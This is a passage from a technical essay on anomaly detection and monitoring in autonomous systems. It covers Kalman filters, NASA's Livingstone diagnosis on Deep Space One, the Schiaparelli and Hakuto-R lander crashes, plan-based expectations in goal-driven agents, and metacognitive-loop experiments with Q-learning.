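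A more serious problem is that the Kalman filter's prediction comes partly from earlier readings of the same sensor. Suppose the speed sensor starts reading 0.3 too high and stays there. With the variances above, the filter corrects its estimate by 56% of each innovation. After three corrections, the prediction is wrong by almost as much as the sensor and the innovation is below 0.03, so neither CUSUM nor the high threshold is likely to raise an alarm. To detect this fault, the monitor needs a prediction that doesn't depend on that sensor.

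### Two routes to one quantity

A system can check a sensor against a second source for the same quantity, which engineers call redundancy. A car, for example, can get its speed from the rotation of its wheels and from successive satellite positions. If the wheels spin on ice, the wheel-based speed goes up but the satellite-based speed doesn't. A second, identical wheel sensor would help if the first one broke, but not on ice, because both would be wrong in the same way. Götzinger (2021) points out in *Self-Aware Reliable Monitoring* that even a perfectly accurate sensor can be used incorrectly, and concludes that a system has to know how reliable its data are.

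A disagreement between two routes doesn't show which is wrong. With a third route, the system can take a majority vote, provided the routes don't tend to fail together. Spacecraft can rarely carry three of everything, but their parts affect each other in known ways, and software can use those connections to work out which part has failed. This is called model-based diagnosis, and NASA's Livingstone software is one of its best-known examples.

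*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes each component as a small set of modes with rules for each one. For example, the electronic driver that operates a valve can be on, off, permanently failed, or failed in a way that a reset will fix. If it is on and receives the command "open", it passes "open" to the valve. It can also enter a failure mode at any step. The engineer models each component separately, then connects the models the way the wires and pipes connect the hardware.

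After each command, Livingstone predicts which modes the components should be in and what the sensors should show. If the readings differ, it searches for combinations of modes that would explain them, starting with the most probable. Not every part needs its own sensor. In Williams and Nayak's example, the main engine of Cassini, helium pressure pushes fuel and oxidiser through a series of valves into the engine, and an accelerometer measures the thrust. If the valves should be open but there is no thrust, the possible causes include a stuck valve or a failure of the valve driver, engine or accelerometer. Other readings then rule some of them out.

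Livingstone uses the same model to choose a repair. If the left engine overheats, the program searches for the way to get thrust from the right one that uses the fewest resources. A small explosive charge moves some of the valves on that side, so they can change position only once and need much more power than ordinary valves. The program therefore fires only the two it needs and uses ordinary valves for the rest.

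Livingstone's models are qualitative, meaning they use a few categories, such as "thrust" and "no thrust", where a Kalman filter would use numbers. Williams and Nayak argue that such models stay correct even if engineers get details of the hardware wrong, and so avoid false diagnoses. A very high threshold on a residual also reduces false alarms, and both methods can miss real faults. An engine that has lost a fifth of its thrust still falls under "thrust", so a monitor with only these two categories will miss the loss.

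### Livingstone on Deep Space One

In May 1999 NASA used Livingstone to help run a real spacecraft, Deep Space One. Livingstone was part of a larger program, Remote Agent, which also contained a planner and an executive to carry out its plans. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how the parts worked together when the executive switched on the camera. Livingstone observed the command and predicted that the switch sensor and the current sensor would both show the camera as on. If they didn't, it worked out the most likely fault and recommended a repair, such as repeating the command or resetting the device. If every repair failed, it reported the camera as unusable. The executive then dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and asked the planner for a new plan, which took 50 to 90 minutes.

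With two sensors on one switch, Livingstone could also tell some sensor faults from device faults. Suppose, for illustration, that the switch and each sensor independently have a 1% chance of failing. If both sensors show the camera as off after the command, either the switch has failed (1%) or both sensors have (0.01%), so the switch is a hundred times more likely to be at fault. If only the current sensor shows the camera as off, that sensor has probably failed, because a failed switch would explain the readings only if the switch sensor had failed too.

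SpaceDaily's *HAL Gets Straight A's* (1999), a reprint of a Jet Propulsion Laboratory press release, describes four faults included in the flight test of Remote Agent. When the camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. It also reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one was stuck.

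However, all four faults were simulated, though *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) notes that they looked real to the software. The flight therefore showed that model-based diagnosis could run on a spacecraft's computer and handle faults its developers had prepared for, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody had put into the models. An earlier simulation came closer to testing such faults. Williams and Nayak reported that Livingstone and its partner programs steered a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite at least half a dozen failures, including simulator bugs that the two researchers hadn't anticipated.

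### An altitude below ground

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 although both of its main landing sensors were working. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), by the ESA inspector general who chaired the inquiry, traces the error through the software.

The lander's inertial measurement unit measured its rotation and acceleration, and its radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software added up the measured rotations to track which way the lander was pointing. It calculated the altitude by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical.

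When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging to and fro. By the time the flag went down, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, with the lander almost upside down. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 kilometres would give an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

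The radar came on at 14:46:19, and the software began comparing its measurements with those of the inertial unit. This check failed for more than five seconds, so the lander did detect an anomaly. But its designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause this. Since the lander couldn't land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use it anyway after a time limit, which it did at 14:46:46. Three seconds later, the software released the parachute because the altitude was below the limit for doing so.

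The thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software was programmed to switch them off once the lander's energy fell below a set value. The estimated altitude was far below ground, which gave the lander a negative potential energy large enough to outweigh its kinetic energy in the calculation. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

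The missing expectation was that the altitude is never negative. Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding it and several others that are nearly as simple. For example, the altitude can't change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, and the lander can't accelerate downwards faster than gravity during the final descent. He also notes that the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. None of these expectations requires a model of how a parachute behaves, and the engineers' model was wrong.

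The extra checks would also have needed a response. Schiaparelli's software had already detected the disagreement between the radar and the inertial unit, and its response made matters worse. The inquiry board believed that the lander might still have landed if it had used the radar to work out which way was down, but it had no backup mode for this. The board also judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, as the engineers expected. Nobody had measured how long it actually stayed up when the unit was accepted from its supplier.

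Redundancy also helped the investigators afterwards. They wanted to know whether the lander had really rotated so fast or the inertial unit had malfunctioned. Because the unit wasn't at the lander's centre of gravity, any rotation also affected its accelerometers. The rotation the investigators calculated from the accelerometer readings agreed well with the gyroscope readings, so the unit had been working properly.

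### A cliff that looked like a sensor fault

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 Moon lander because the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. According to ispace (2023), the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply and no longer matched the altitude the software expected.

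The software included a filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor broke. The filter rejected any measurement too far from the software's own estimate. It treated the jump at the rim as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

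The filter's expectation would have been reasonable on a flat approach. But ispace changed the landing site after February 2021, when it completed the critical design review that settled the detailed design. The company says the change affected its plans for testing and that its simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Mehta (2023) reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, gave more detail at a briefing. He said the company had tested extensively for a site on the plains of Lacus Somniorum, then chose the one in Atlas crater only a month before the launch in December 2022. If the engineers had recorded that the filter's expectation depended on gentle terrain, the change of site would have given them a reason to revise it.

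Schiaparelli's software had no expectation that would have exposed an impossible altitude, while ispace's had one that was wrong for its route. In both landers the altitude sensor was right and the software's estimate was wrong, but both designs treated a disagreement between the two as a sensor fault. A general rule to keep using a suspect altimeter, or to discard it, would not have been safe, since Schiaparelli's software kept using its radar and ispace's discarded its laser rangefinder. Both designs also needed a way to test the software's estimate.

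The altimeter readings after ispace's lander passed the crater rim could have shown whether the sensor was still working. A broken altimeter might report anything, but a working one would have shown the altitude falling steadily at the lander's rate of descent. A monitor that compared the two rates would have had good evidence that the sensor was working and that the altitude estimate was too low by a constant amount.

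A Kalman filter can also reconsider a rejected reading without any extra rule. Whenever it skips a correction, its prediction becomes less certain, so S grows and the same difference counts for less. Suppose that, in the speed example, the prediction's variance grows by 0.028 with each rejection. If the vehicle really is going 0.9 metres per second faster than predicted, the statistic falls from 9 to 3.5 by the fifth reading after the first rejection, so the filter accepts that reading, half a second after the first rejection. This works only if Q allows for changes as large as those the system may meet, and a Q chosen for a plain would be too small for a 3-kilometre cliff. It would be better there to calculate the expected readings from a map of the ground along the route.

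### Healthy parts and a failed task

Checking every sensor and actuator against correct expectations doesn't show whether the system is achieving anything. The vehicle could have passed these checks while it pushed against the fence. ispace's lander could have passed them too if its designers had removed the filter but sent the lander to the wrong crater. A real example occurred on Deep Space One during the test of Livingstone.

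Around seven in the morning on 18 May 1999, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. Nayak and colleagues write that the plan had stopped advancing, but that telemetry showed Remote Agent and the spacecraft were otherwise healthy. Two of the executive's threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time) were each waiting for a signal from the other. This deadlock depended on which thread reached a certain point first, and it had not happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

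Livingstone did not report a fault because it compared the state of the hardware with the commands. The executive had never sent the command to stop the engine, so a running engine matched the commands. The team stopped the experiment and found the error that afternoon. According to the press release, Remote Agent supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug, but people had noticed the problem and had to query the program to find out more.

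Three days later, during a shorter second test, Remote Agent did stop by itself while starting the engine, because some supporting software had failed to confirm that the engine had moved to its next state. Nayak and colleagues consider stopping the correct response, even though Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. Unlike in the earlier failure, Remote Agent expected a confirmation during the start-up sequence, so its absence was an anomaly.

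To detect the deadlock on board, the software would have needed an expectation about the plan, such as a time by which thrusting should end. The check would also have had to run outside the two blocked threads, like Cassini's command-loss timer, because a monitor inside either thread would have stopped with the plan.

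## Expectations about actions and plans

A plan can supply such expectations. A planner needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes, and from this it can compute what should be true after each step. The engineers who built Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, used plans this way more than fifty years ago.

### Shakey's triangle tables

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, described each action with three lists: preconditions that must be true before the robot acts, facts that the action adds, and facts that it deletes. Many later planners keep this scheme. Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a storeroom to a desk. At the start, the robot is in the storeroom, the parcel is on the shelf, the door is open and a lamp is on. The goal is "parcel on desk", and the plan has four actions.

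| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up | robot in store, parcel on shelf | holding parcel, shelf empty | parcel on shelf |
| 2. Pass the door | robot in store, door open | robot in corridor | robot in store |
| 3. Drive to the desk | robot in corridor | robot at desk | robot in corridor |
| 4. Put down | robot at desk, holding parcel | parcel on desk | holding parcel |

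In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described the triangle table, which stores a plan together with the conditions it depends on. Each row stands for a moment in the plan, and each column shows where its facts come from. A tick marks a fact that the next action needs or, in the last row, a fact that the goal needs.

| | True from the start | Added by picking up | Added by passing the door | Added by driving | Added by putting down |
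|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before action 1 | robot in store ✓, parcel on shelf ✓ | | | | |
| Before action 2 | robot in store ✓, door open ✓ | holding parcel, shelf empty | | | |
| Before action 3 | | holding parcel, shelf empty | robot in corridor ✓ | | |
| Before action 4 | | holding parcel ✓, shelf empty | | robot at desk ✓ | |
| End | | shelf empty | | robot at desk | parcel on desk ✓ |

To find out what must be true before action 3, the program takes the row for action 3 and every row below it, but only the columns for the start and for actions 1 and 2. This block is called a kernel, and its ticked facts are "robot in corridor" and "holding parcel". If both are true, the rest of the plan should work.

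After each action, Shakey's execution program looked for the latest kernel whose ticked facts were all true, and continued from there. The parcel robot can therefore repeat a step that failed or skip one that has become unnecessary. If its gripper misses the parcel, the conditions for picking it up are still true, so the robot tries again. If somebody else has already put the parcel on the desk, it stops. But if the parcel falls in the corridor, no kernel fits and the robot needs a new plan.

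### Five ways to expect a parcel

The triangle table is one of several ways to get expectations from a plan. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares five ways. In the formulas below, preᵢ, addᵢ and delᵢ are the three lists of action i, n is the number of actions, and g is the goal. The last column shows what the robot expects in each case just after it has passed the door.

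| Kind | Expected after action i | In the example, after action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | addᵢ ∪ preᵢ₊₁ | robot in corridor |
| State | sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ, where s₀ is the whole starting state | robot in corridor, holding parcel, shelf empty, door open, lamp on |
| Informed | infᵢ = (infᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ, where inf₀ is empty | robot in corridor, holding parcel, shelf empty |
| Regression | regᵢ = (regᵢ₊₁ − addᵢ₊₁) ∪ preᵢ₊₁, where regₙ = g | robot in corridor, holding parcel |
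| Goldilocks | goldᵢ = (goldᵢ₊₁ − addᵢ₊₁) ∪ preᵢ₊₁, where goldₙ = infₙ | robot in corridor, holding parcel, shelf empty |

Immediate expectations cover only the action just finished and the one about to start. State expectations project the whole starting state forward, and the observed state must match the projection exactly. Informed expectations also work forwards, but they start empty and include only the changes the robot has made. Regression works backwards from the goal and keeps only the conditions that the remaining actions and the goal require. In this example, it gives the same conditions as the kernels of the triangle table.

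The five kinds react differently when something happens during the delivery.

| Event | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel falls as the robot passes the door | Only at the desk | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The lamp goes out | – | Alarm | – | – | – |
| The door closes behind the robot | – | Alarm | – | – | – |
| Somebody puts another parcel on the shelf behind it | – | Alarm | Alarm | – | Alarm |
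| The door closes before the robot reaches it | Alarm | Alarm | – | Alarm | Alarm |

With immediate expectations, the robot drives the whole corridor without its parcel, because driving doesn't require one. It detects the loss only when it checks the preconditions for putting the parcel down.

The lamp and the door behind the robot affect only the state expectations. Both alarms are unnecessary here, but the door alarm would be useful if the plan included a trip back for a second parcel. Regression would then raise it too, because "door open" would be a precondition of a later action.

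If the robot checks only its informed expectations, it won't notice the door closing in front of it, because it didn't open the door. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) claim in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* that whenever the informed expectations hold, the regression expectations hold too. The closed door is a counterexample because the robot can't carry out the rest of its plan, even though it is still holding the parcel and the shelf is still empty. The paper's agents avoid this problem because they also check each action's preconditions before executing it.

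According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, every kind of expectation except the immediate one guarantees that an agent has reached its goals when it finishes. They make an exception for informed expectations if a goal was already true at the start. For example, if the door was already open and also had to be open at the end, an agent using informed expectations would never check it.

Regression suits agents that have an explicit goal and a complete plan, but many planners are hierarchical. They receive a task, such as "deliver the post", and split it into smaller tasks until only actions are left. Such a task may not specify which facts should be true at the end. Goldilocks expectations are therefore computed by treating everything the plan will have brought about as the goal and working backwards from that. The drawback is that side effects count as goals too, which is why a new parcel on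 the shelf triggers an alarm.

Hierarchical plans also help with monitoring because their larger tasks can have their own preconditions. Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila (2015), in *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, use them to check a plan's overall course without comparing the complete state. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give an example from a strategy game. A unit can leave any region it occupies, but the larger task may require the player to control that region. If an opponent moves in, the unit can still carry out its next action, even though it no longer has a reason to. An agent that checks only individual actions would notice the problem later, after making moves it could have avoided.

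### Changing the goal

Most of this work belongs to research on goal-driven autonomy, in which an agent can respond to an anomaly by changing its goal as well as its plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a four-step cycle in which the agent detects a discrepancy (their word for an anomaly), explains it, formulates one or more new goals, and selects the goal to pursue next. If the agent detects no discrepancy, it skips the other steps and continues with its plan.

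In their example, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. A system that could only replan would look for another way to deliver the equipment. A goal-driven agent could do the same, but it could also abandon the mission and send the ships home, or stop the convoy while the escorts identify the vessel.

The cycle resembles the metacognitive loop, except that it explains the problem instead of assessing it and chooses goals instead of repairs. Both depend on the first step, noticing the problem. If the parcel robot has only immediate expectations, even an excellent method for choosing goals won't help it until it reaches the desk.

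### The price of looking

Checking facts takes time and energy, which the discussion so far has ignored, and a robot in the corridor can't see the shelf. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2016), in *Informed Expectations to Guide GDA Agents in Partially Observable Environments*, gave each act of sensing a cost. In their 2020 article, they prove that minimizing the total cost is at least as hard as finding a shortest plan, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The lowest-cost choice is also clear only in hindsight, because the agent can't predict what will change while it isn't sensing.

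Dannenhauer and colleagues compared several kinds of expectations in two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, an agent has to make a signal by activating enough beacons, wood fires or flares, any of which may go out after the agent moves on. The agent always sees its own square and the four adjacent ones, and each check further away counts one unit against it. In Blockscraft, the agent builds a tower of ten blocks while other agents, which it can't see, add and remove blocks. It always sees the top two blocks of each tower, and checking the rest counts against it.

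In the first experiment, Dannenhauer and colleagues ran 1,000 random scenarios in each world, and the agents stopped as soon as they believed they had reached the goal. In Marsworld, each type of signal had a 20% chance of failing with every action. Agents with immediate expectations, or none, missed most of their goals because they never learned about failures outside their view. Agents with informed or "eager" expectations reached every goal, but the eager ones did much more sensing. Eager expectations cover everything the agent believes about the world, so they resemble state expectations. The comparison left out regression because it needs a complete plan, and these agents chose their actions one at a time.

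The second experiment let the agents check whether they had reached their goal before stopping, and continue if they hadn't. All of them reached all their goals, so they differed only in how much sensing they did. The failure rate in Marsworld was now 35%. The table gives the average amount of sensing, as a percentage of the maximum possible, for agents that checked their informed expectations at different intervals. Between these checks, they used immediate expectations.

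| Agent checks its informed expectations | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Only when it believes it has finished | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Checking every five actions had the lowest cost in both worlds. It also performed best in an earlier test of 100 scenarios on a ten-by-ten grid, reported in *Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents with Sensing Costs* by Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Kondrakunta. An agent that checks too often incurs the cost of many checks that find nothing, while one that checks too rarely repeatedly concludes that it has finished, incurs the cost of verifying the goal, finds that something has failed and has to continue.

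The best interval depends on how quickly the world changes, so there is no reason to expect five to be right elsewhere. The experiment also didn't penalize noticing a failure late. A robot that checked every five actions would finish the four-step delivery before its first full check and discover the lost parcel only at the desk. If a lost parcel is expensive, or somebody might trip over it, the robot should check more often than these figures suggest. Dannenhauer and colleagues also didn't count needless alarms, so their results compare the effort of checking but not of reacting to irrelevant changes.

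### When an action can turn out in several ways

The parcel plan assumes that each action has one outcome. If an action can have several, the planner produces a policy, which assigns an action to each state the agent may reach. Immediate and informed expectations need little adjustment, because the agent can see which outcome occurred and use its effects. Regression is harder, because the conditions needed later depend on which outcomes occur.

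*Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains* (Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, 2018) gives each condition a weight, which is the share of possible futures that depend on it. Suppose a corridor is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and the robot needs the lift only if the corridor is blocked. Then "lift working" has a weight of 0.5. The agent detects a discrepancy when the observed state would rule out more than half of the remaining futures, assuming all outcomes are equally likely. A broken lift would therefore not count as a discrepancy, but it would under the version in the 2019 taxonomy, which sets the threshold at "at least 50%".

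Neither limit reflects what is at stake. A robot that learns in the storeroom that the lift is broken could easily wait or choose another route, so a much smaller risk of getting stuck might justify an alarm. A designer who knows the probabilities and consequences could set the limit accordingly.

Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila tested their definitions in a world where an agent builds a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist sets blocks on fire. Each attempt to stack a block has a 50% chance of knocking the whole tower over. Each action the agent takes adds one to the cost for every burning block. A run fails if the final tower contains a burning block or has fewer than ten blocks.

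Agents with immediate or regression expectations failed almost every time. They stopped after ten actions without detecting that the tower had fallen. Regression probably did so badly because the hierarchical planner supplied a task with no explicit goal, such as a tower ten blocks high, to work back from. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila write that regression is sufficient when the goals are known. Informed and goldilocks expectations both avoided failure, but informed expectations had by far the highest cost. They didn't identify which blocks the agent would need later, so the agent let those blocks burn until it was about to pick them up. Goldilocks expectations did identify them, so the agent put those fires out immediately.

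### How much fuel should be left?

A fact such as "holding parcel" is either true or false, and some numbers can be checked almost as simply. For example, an agent in a strategy game that orders ten archers can expect exactly ten and, if fewer appear, set a new goal of training the rest. But a vehicle's fuel use never exactly matches the prediction, so an expectation about fuel needs bounds. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila (2020) therefore extend the taxonomy to intervals in *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*.

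In their example, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and makes four moves, each of which uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units. After three moves, the informed expectation is that it has between 6.7 and 7.3 units left. Regression requires only enough fuel for the last move, which is at least 1.1 units. If the gauge shows 5.0, the rover can finish its plan but has used far more fuel than expected, perhaps because of a leak.

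In this version, a goldilocks expectation checks both intervals. The original method doesn't work for numbers, because projecting a quantity forwards and then working backwards returns its starting value. With both intervals, the agent can distinguish a plan that will fail from one that is going worse than expected, which may call for a different response.

One of the definitions needs a correction. When regression passes back through an action, the action's precondition replaces any requirement already computed for the same quantity. With two moves left, the agent would need only 1.1 units under this rule, the precondition of the next move, although the two moves together may use 2.2. The agent should keep the stricter requirement.

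Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila ran 200 trials in each of two worlds. In their version of Marsworld, a rover had to light three beacons. After each action, the rover had a 5% chance of damage that increased its fuel use and another 5% chance of losing some of the separate fuel for the beacons. In their version of Blockscraft, the agent collected blocks of one colour in a store with a weight limit, while another actor sometimes took blocks the agent needed or put extra ones into its store. The table shows how many trials failed.

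| Expectations | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0% | about 70% |
| Informed | 27% | 29% |
| Regression without goals | 0% | about 70% |
| Regression from goals | 0% | 0% |
| Goldilocks | 0% | 0% |

Informed expectations failed in Marsworld because the agent tried to light beacons without enough fuel. As in the closed-door example, an agent that checks only the effects of its past actions can attempt an action it can't perform. Agents using either form of regression completed every trial but used the most fuel, because they didn't detect the damage until too little fuel remained to finish the plan. The results for immediate expectations are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as checks on preconditions only, but describes them as monitoring effects in Marsworld.

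Intervals also become less useful as a plan gets longer. A trip of 100 moves should use between 90 and 110 units, so a vehicle could waste nearly 10 units without leaving the interval. If the variation is random and independent between moves, the total will nearly always be within about 2 units of 100. A monitor that adds up variances, like the Kalman filter, would detect a loss much sooner than one that adds up worst cases. The interval is safer if the errors are correlated, for example because the whole route is uphill.

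### Actions that never end

Under the definitions so far, the agent checks its expectations between actions. If a trolley blocks the corridor and the robot pushes against it, the action "drive to the desk" never ends, so the check that should follow it never runs. Remote Agent had a similar problem on Deep Space One, when its plan stopped advancing and the engine kept running.

*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* makes expectations depend on time rather than on the last completed action. If a robot drives at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second, it should have covered 4.5 to 5.5 metres after five seconds, and a monitor can check this while the robot is still driving. The method also handles overlapping actions, such as a camera zooming while it turns, by adding each action's effects for as long as that action lasts. The paper includes a proof that if the regression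 expectations hold at a given moment, the rest of the plan will achieve the goal, provided that nothing else interferes and the actions work as described.

### If the action model is wrong

That last assumption applies to all plan-based expectations. The planner derives them from its action model, which describes what each action requires and changes, so an error in the model becomes an error in the expectations.

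Suppose a robot's camera can't find the desk in the dark, but the designer forgot to list "lamp on" as a precondition for driving there. If the lamp goes out, regression raises no alarm because the lamp is irrelevant in the model. State expectations do raise one, even though they contain no information about the camera either. An alarm that is needless according to the model may therefore be useful in practice. Regression takes little computation because it leaves out whatever the model treats as irrelevant, so a designer should use it alone only if the list of preconditions is reliable.

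If the model lists an empty shelf as an effect of picking up a parcel, but the shelf holds several parcels, the informed expectations will fail on every delivery. A single anomaly doesn't show whether the world or the model is at fault. In an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a vehicle that doesn't move may be stuck in mud, or it may have a mechanical failure, so that the model no longer describes it. An anomaly that recurs with the same action in different places suggests a fault in the model or the machine. For such cases, the taxonomy includes a sixth kind, metacognitive expectations, which concern the agent's own reasoning.

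An agent can also learn its action model from experience, which saves the designer from writing it but makes the expectations less certain. For example, if a lamp was on during every delivery a robot recorded, the data can't show whether the robot needs the lamp. Including the lamp as a precondition in the model may cause false alarms, and leaving it out may cause missed detections. To find out which model is right, the designer needs data from some deliveries with the lamp off.

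Learned effects are also usually frequencies. If picking up a parcel worked in 97 of 100 attempts, one failure doesn't contradict the model, although the robot still has to try again. Three failures in a row would be strong evidence that something has changed, because they would happen by chance fewer than 3 times in 100,000 if the attempts were independent. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over several actions, as CUSUM does with small residuals.

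If the agent continues to learn while it works, its expectations can adapt to a fault. Suppose the gripper wears out slowly and its success rate falls from 97% to 80%. A model that keeps updating will come to predict 80%, so the agent won't detect a problem. The same thing happens when a Kalman filter adjusts to a faulty speed sensor. The designer can prevent this by keeping a copy of the original model and comparing the gripper's current success rate with the rate that copy predicts.

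## Expectations about learned behaviour

Many robots have no action model from which a program could compute expectations. They choose their actions with a learned policy, a function from observations to actions that is learned by trial and error or from human demonstrations. Such a policy does not list preconditions or effects, so its designers can only record how it performs when all is well and expect the same in future. They must therefore decide which quantities to record. The group that developed the metacognitive loop (MCL) faced this choice in an early experiment with a very simple learner.

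### A grid with two rewards

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, placed a program in an imaginary grid of eight by eight squares, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The program could move in four directions, and after collecting a reward it started again from a random square. It used Q-learning, which stores a value for every action in every square. The value estimates how much reward the action will eventually lead to, and the program updates it after each step:

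Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the current square, a is the action, r is the reward received, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action b in the next square, s′. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each experience moved the value halfway to the new estimate. The discount γ was 0.9, so a reward lost a tenth of its value for each step of delay. The program usually took the action with the highest value, but 5% of the time it chose at random, to keep exploring.

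After 10,000 steps, the program had learned good routes. The experimenters then changed the values of the two rewards without warning and let it run for another 10,000 steps. They tried 22 different changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance as the reward per step divided by the best possible reward per step. They estimated the size of each change with a formula:

size = T/16 + 3V₊ + V₋

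T is the number of squares in which the best direction changes, V₊ is the number of rewards that go from negative to positive, and V₋ is the number that go from positive to negative. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 has a size of 0, because the best routes stay the same. Swapping 10 and −10 has a size of 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. A reward that turns positive counts three times as much as one that turns negative, because the program has learned to avoid that corner and will discover the improvement only through a random move.

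Q-learning adapts to such changes by itself because it never stops learning. But the larger the change, the worse it performed over the next 10,000 steps (correlation −0.85).

### Three violations and a fresh start

The experimenters then added several versions of MCL. All of them waited for three violated expectations before responding.

| Version | What violates an expectation | Response | Average performance after the change |
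|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | – | – | 0.530 |
| Simple MCL | The expected reward doesn't arrive (three times in a row) | Relearn from scratch | 0.545 |
| Sensitive MCL | An unexpected reward, three times the expected number of steps between rewards, or a fall in the average reward per step to 85% of the expected value | Relearn from scratch | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | As for sensitive MCL | 80% random moves for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
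| Decaying exploration | As for sensitive MCL | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 steps | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated MCL | As for sensitive MCL, but with a limit of 80% for the average | Relearn or explore, depending on severity | 0.567 |

Simple MCL did much better than plain Q-learning after large changes and slightly worse after small ones. When the rewards of 19 and 21 changed places, for example, it discarded routes that were still good. It was also slow to detect a reward that had turned negative, because the program avoided that corner after about two visits and the third violation had to happen by chance. Sensitive MCL detected such changes sooner, but it reacted to minor problems and sometimes used three or four policies in one run.

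Exploration lowered performance at first but improved it later. The steady explorers reached 0.70 over the last 2,000 steps, compared with 0.60 for plain Q-learning, but they came last over the whole period. Their response would suit a world that stays the same for a long time after each change.

Sophisticated MCL chose between relearning and exploring by giving each violation a number of points:

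- A late reward or a low average gets 2 points.
- A reward that has changed sign gets 4 points, or 2 if it used to be positive but no higher than the average reward.
- A reward that was above average and has lost more than a quarter of its value gets 3 points.
- Any other unexpected reward gets 1 point.

If three violations added up to more than seven points, the program relearned everything. Otherwise it raised its share of random moves by ten percentage points for each violation point and let the increase fade over 2,000 steps. It ignored further violations during those steps so that the response had time to work.

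This version had the best average, but three violations that concern only late rewards and low averages add up to six points at most, so the program never relearned unless it had also received a reward of unexpected value. After a change of sign, it tended to avoid the corner where it would have received one. Anderson and colleagues report that sophisticated MCL could therefore do worse than sensitive MCL after the largest changes. In their earlier essay, Anderson and Perlis had instead reported the weakness after mid-sized changes. Those may be difficult for a different reason. Their points probably fall close to the limit, so small chance differences in what the program detects decide which response it chooses. According to both papers, sophisticated MCL did at least as well as plain Q-learning throughout.

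This version of MCL averaged 7% higher than plain Q-learning. The gain would probably be smaller in a new world, because Anderson and colleagues designed this version after seeing where earlier ones had failed on the same 22 changes. They also tested two other learning algorithms, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, which coped with the changes about as well as Q-learning did. From this they concluded that MCL would help those algorithms as much as it helped Q-learning.

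The paper also gives a general condition for when monitoring improves performance:

D × V > F × I

D is the number of real problems detected, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from responding to one. Sensitive MCL detected more problems than simple MCL but gained almost nothing overall, because each false alarm made it lose everything it had learned.

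### Why count the steps between rewards?

Anderson and Perlis don't explain why the time between rewards was a much better indicator than the average reward per step, but the geometry of the grid suggests a reason.

Suppose one corner is worth 10 and the other −10. The shortest route from a random square to the good corner takes 7 steps on average and at most 13. Sensitive MCL raises an alarm when a reward takes three times as long as expected, here 21 steps. A program that has learned the route will rarely take that long, even with a few random moves, but one that is going round in circles will soon reach the 21-step limit.

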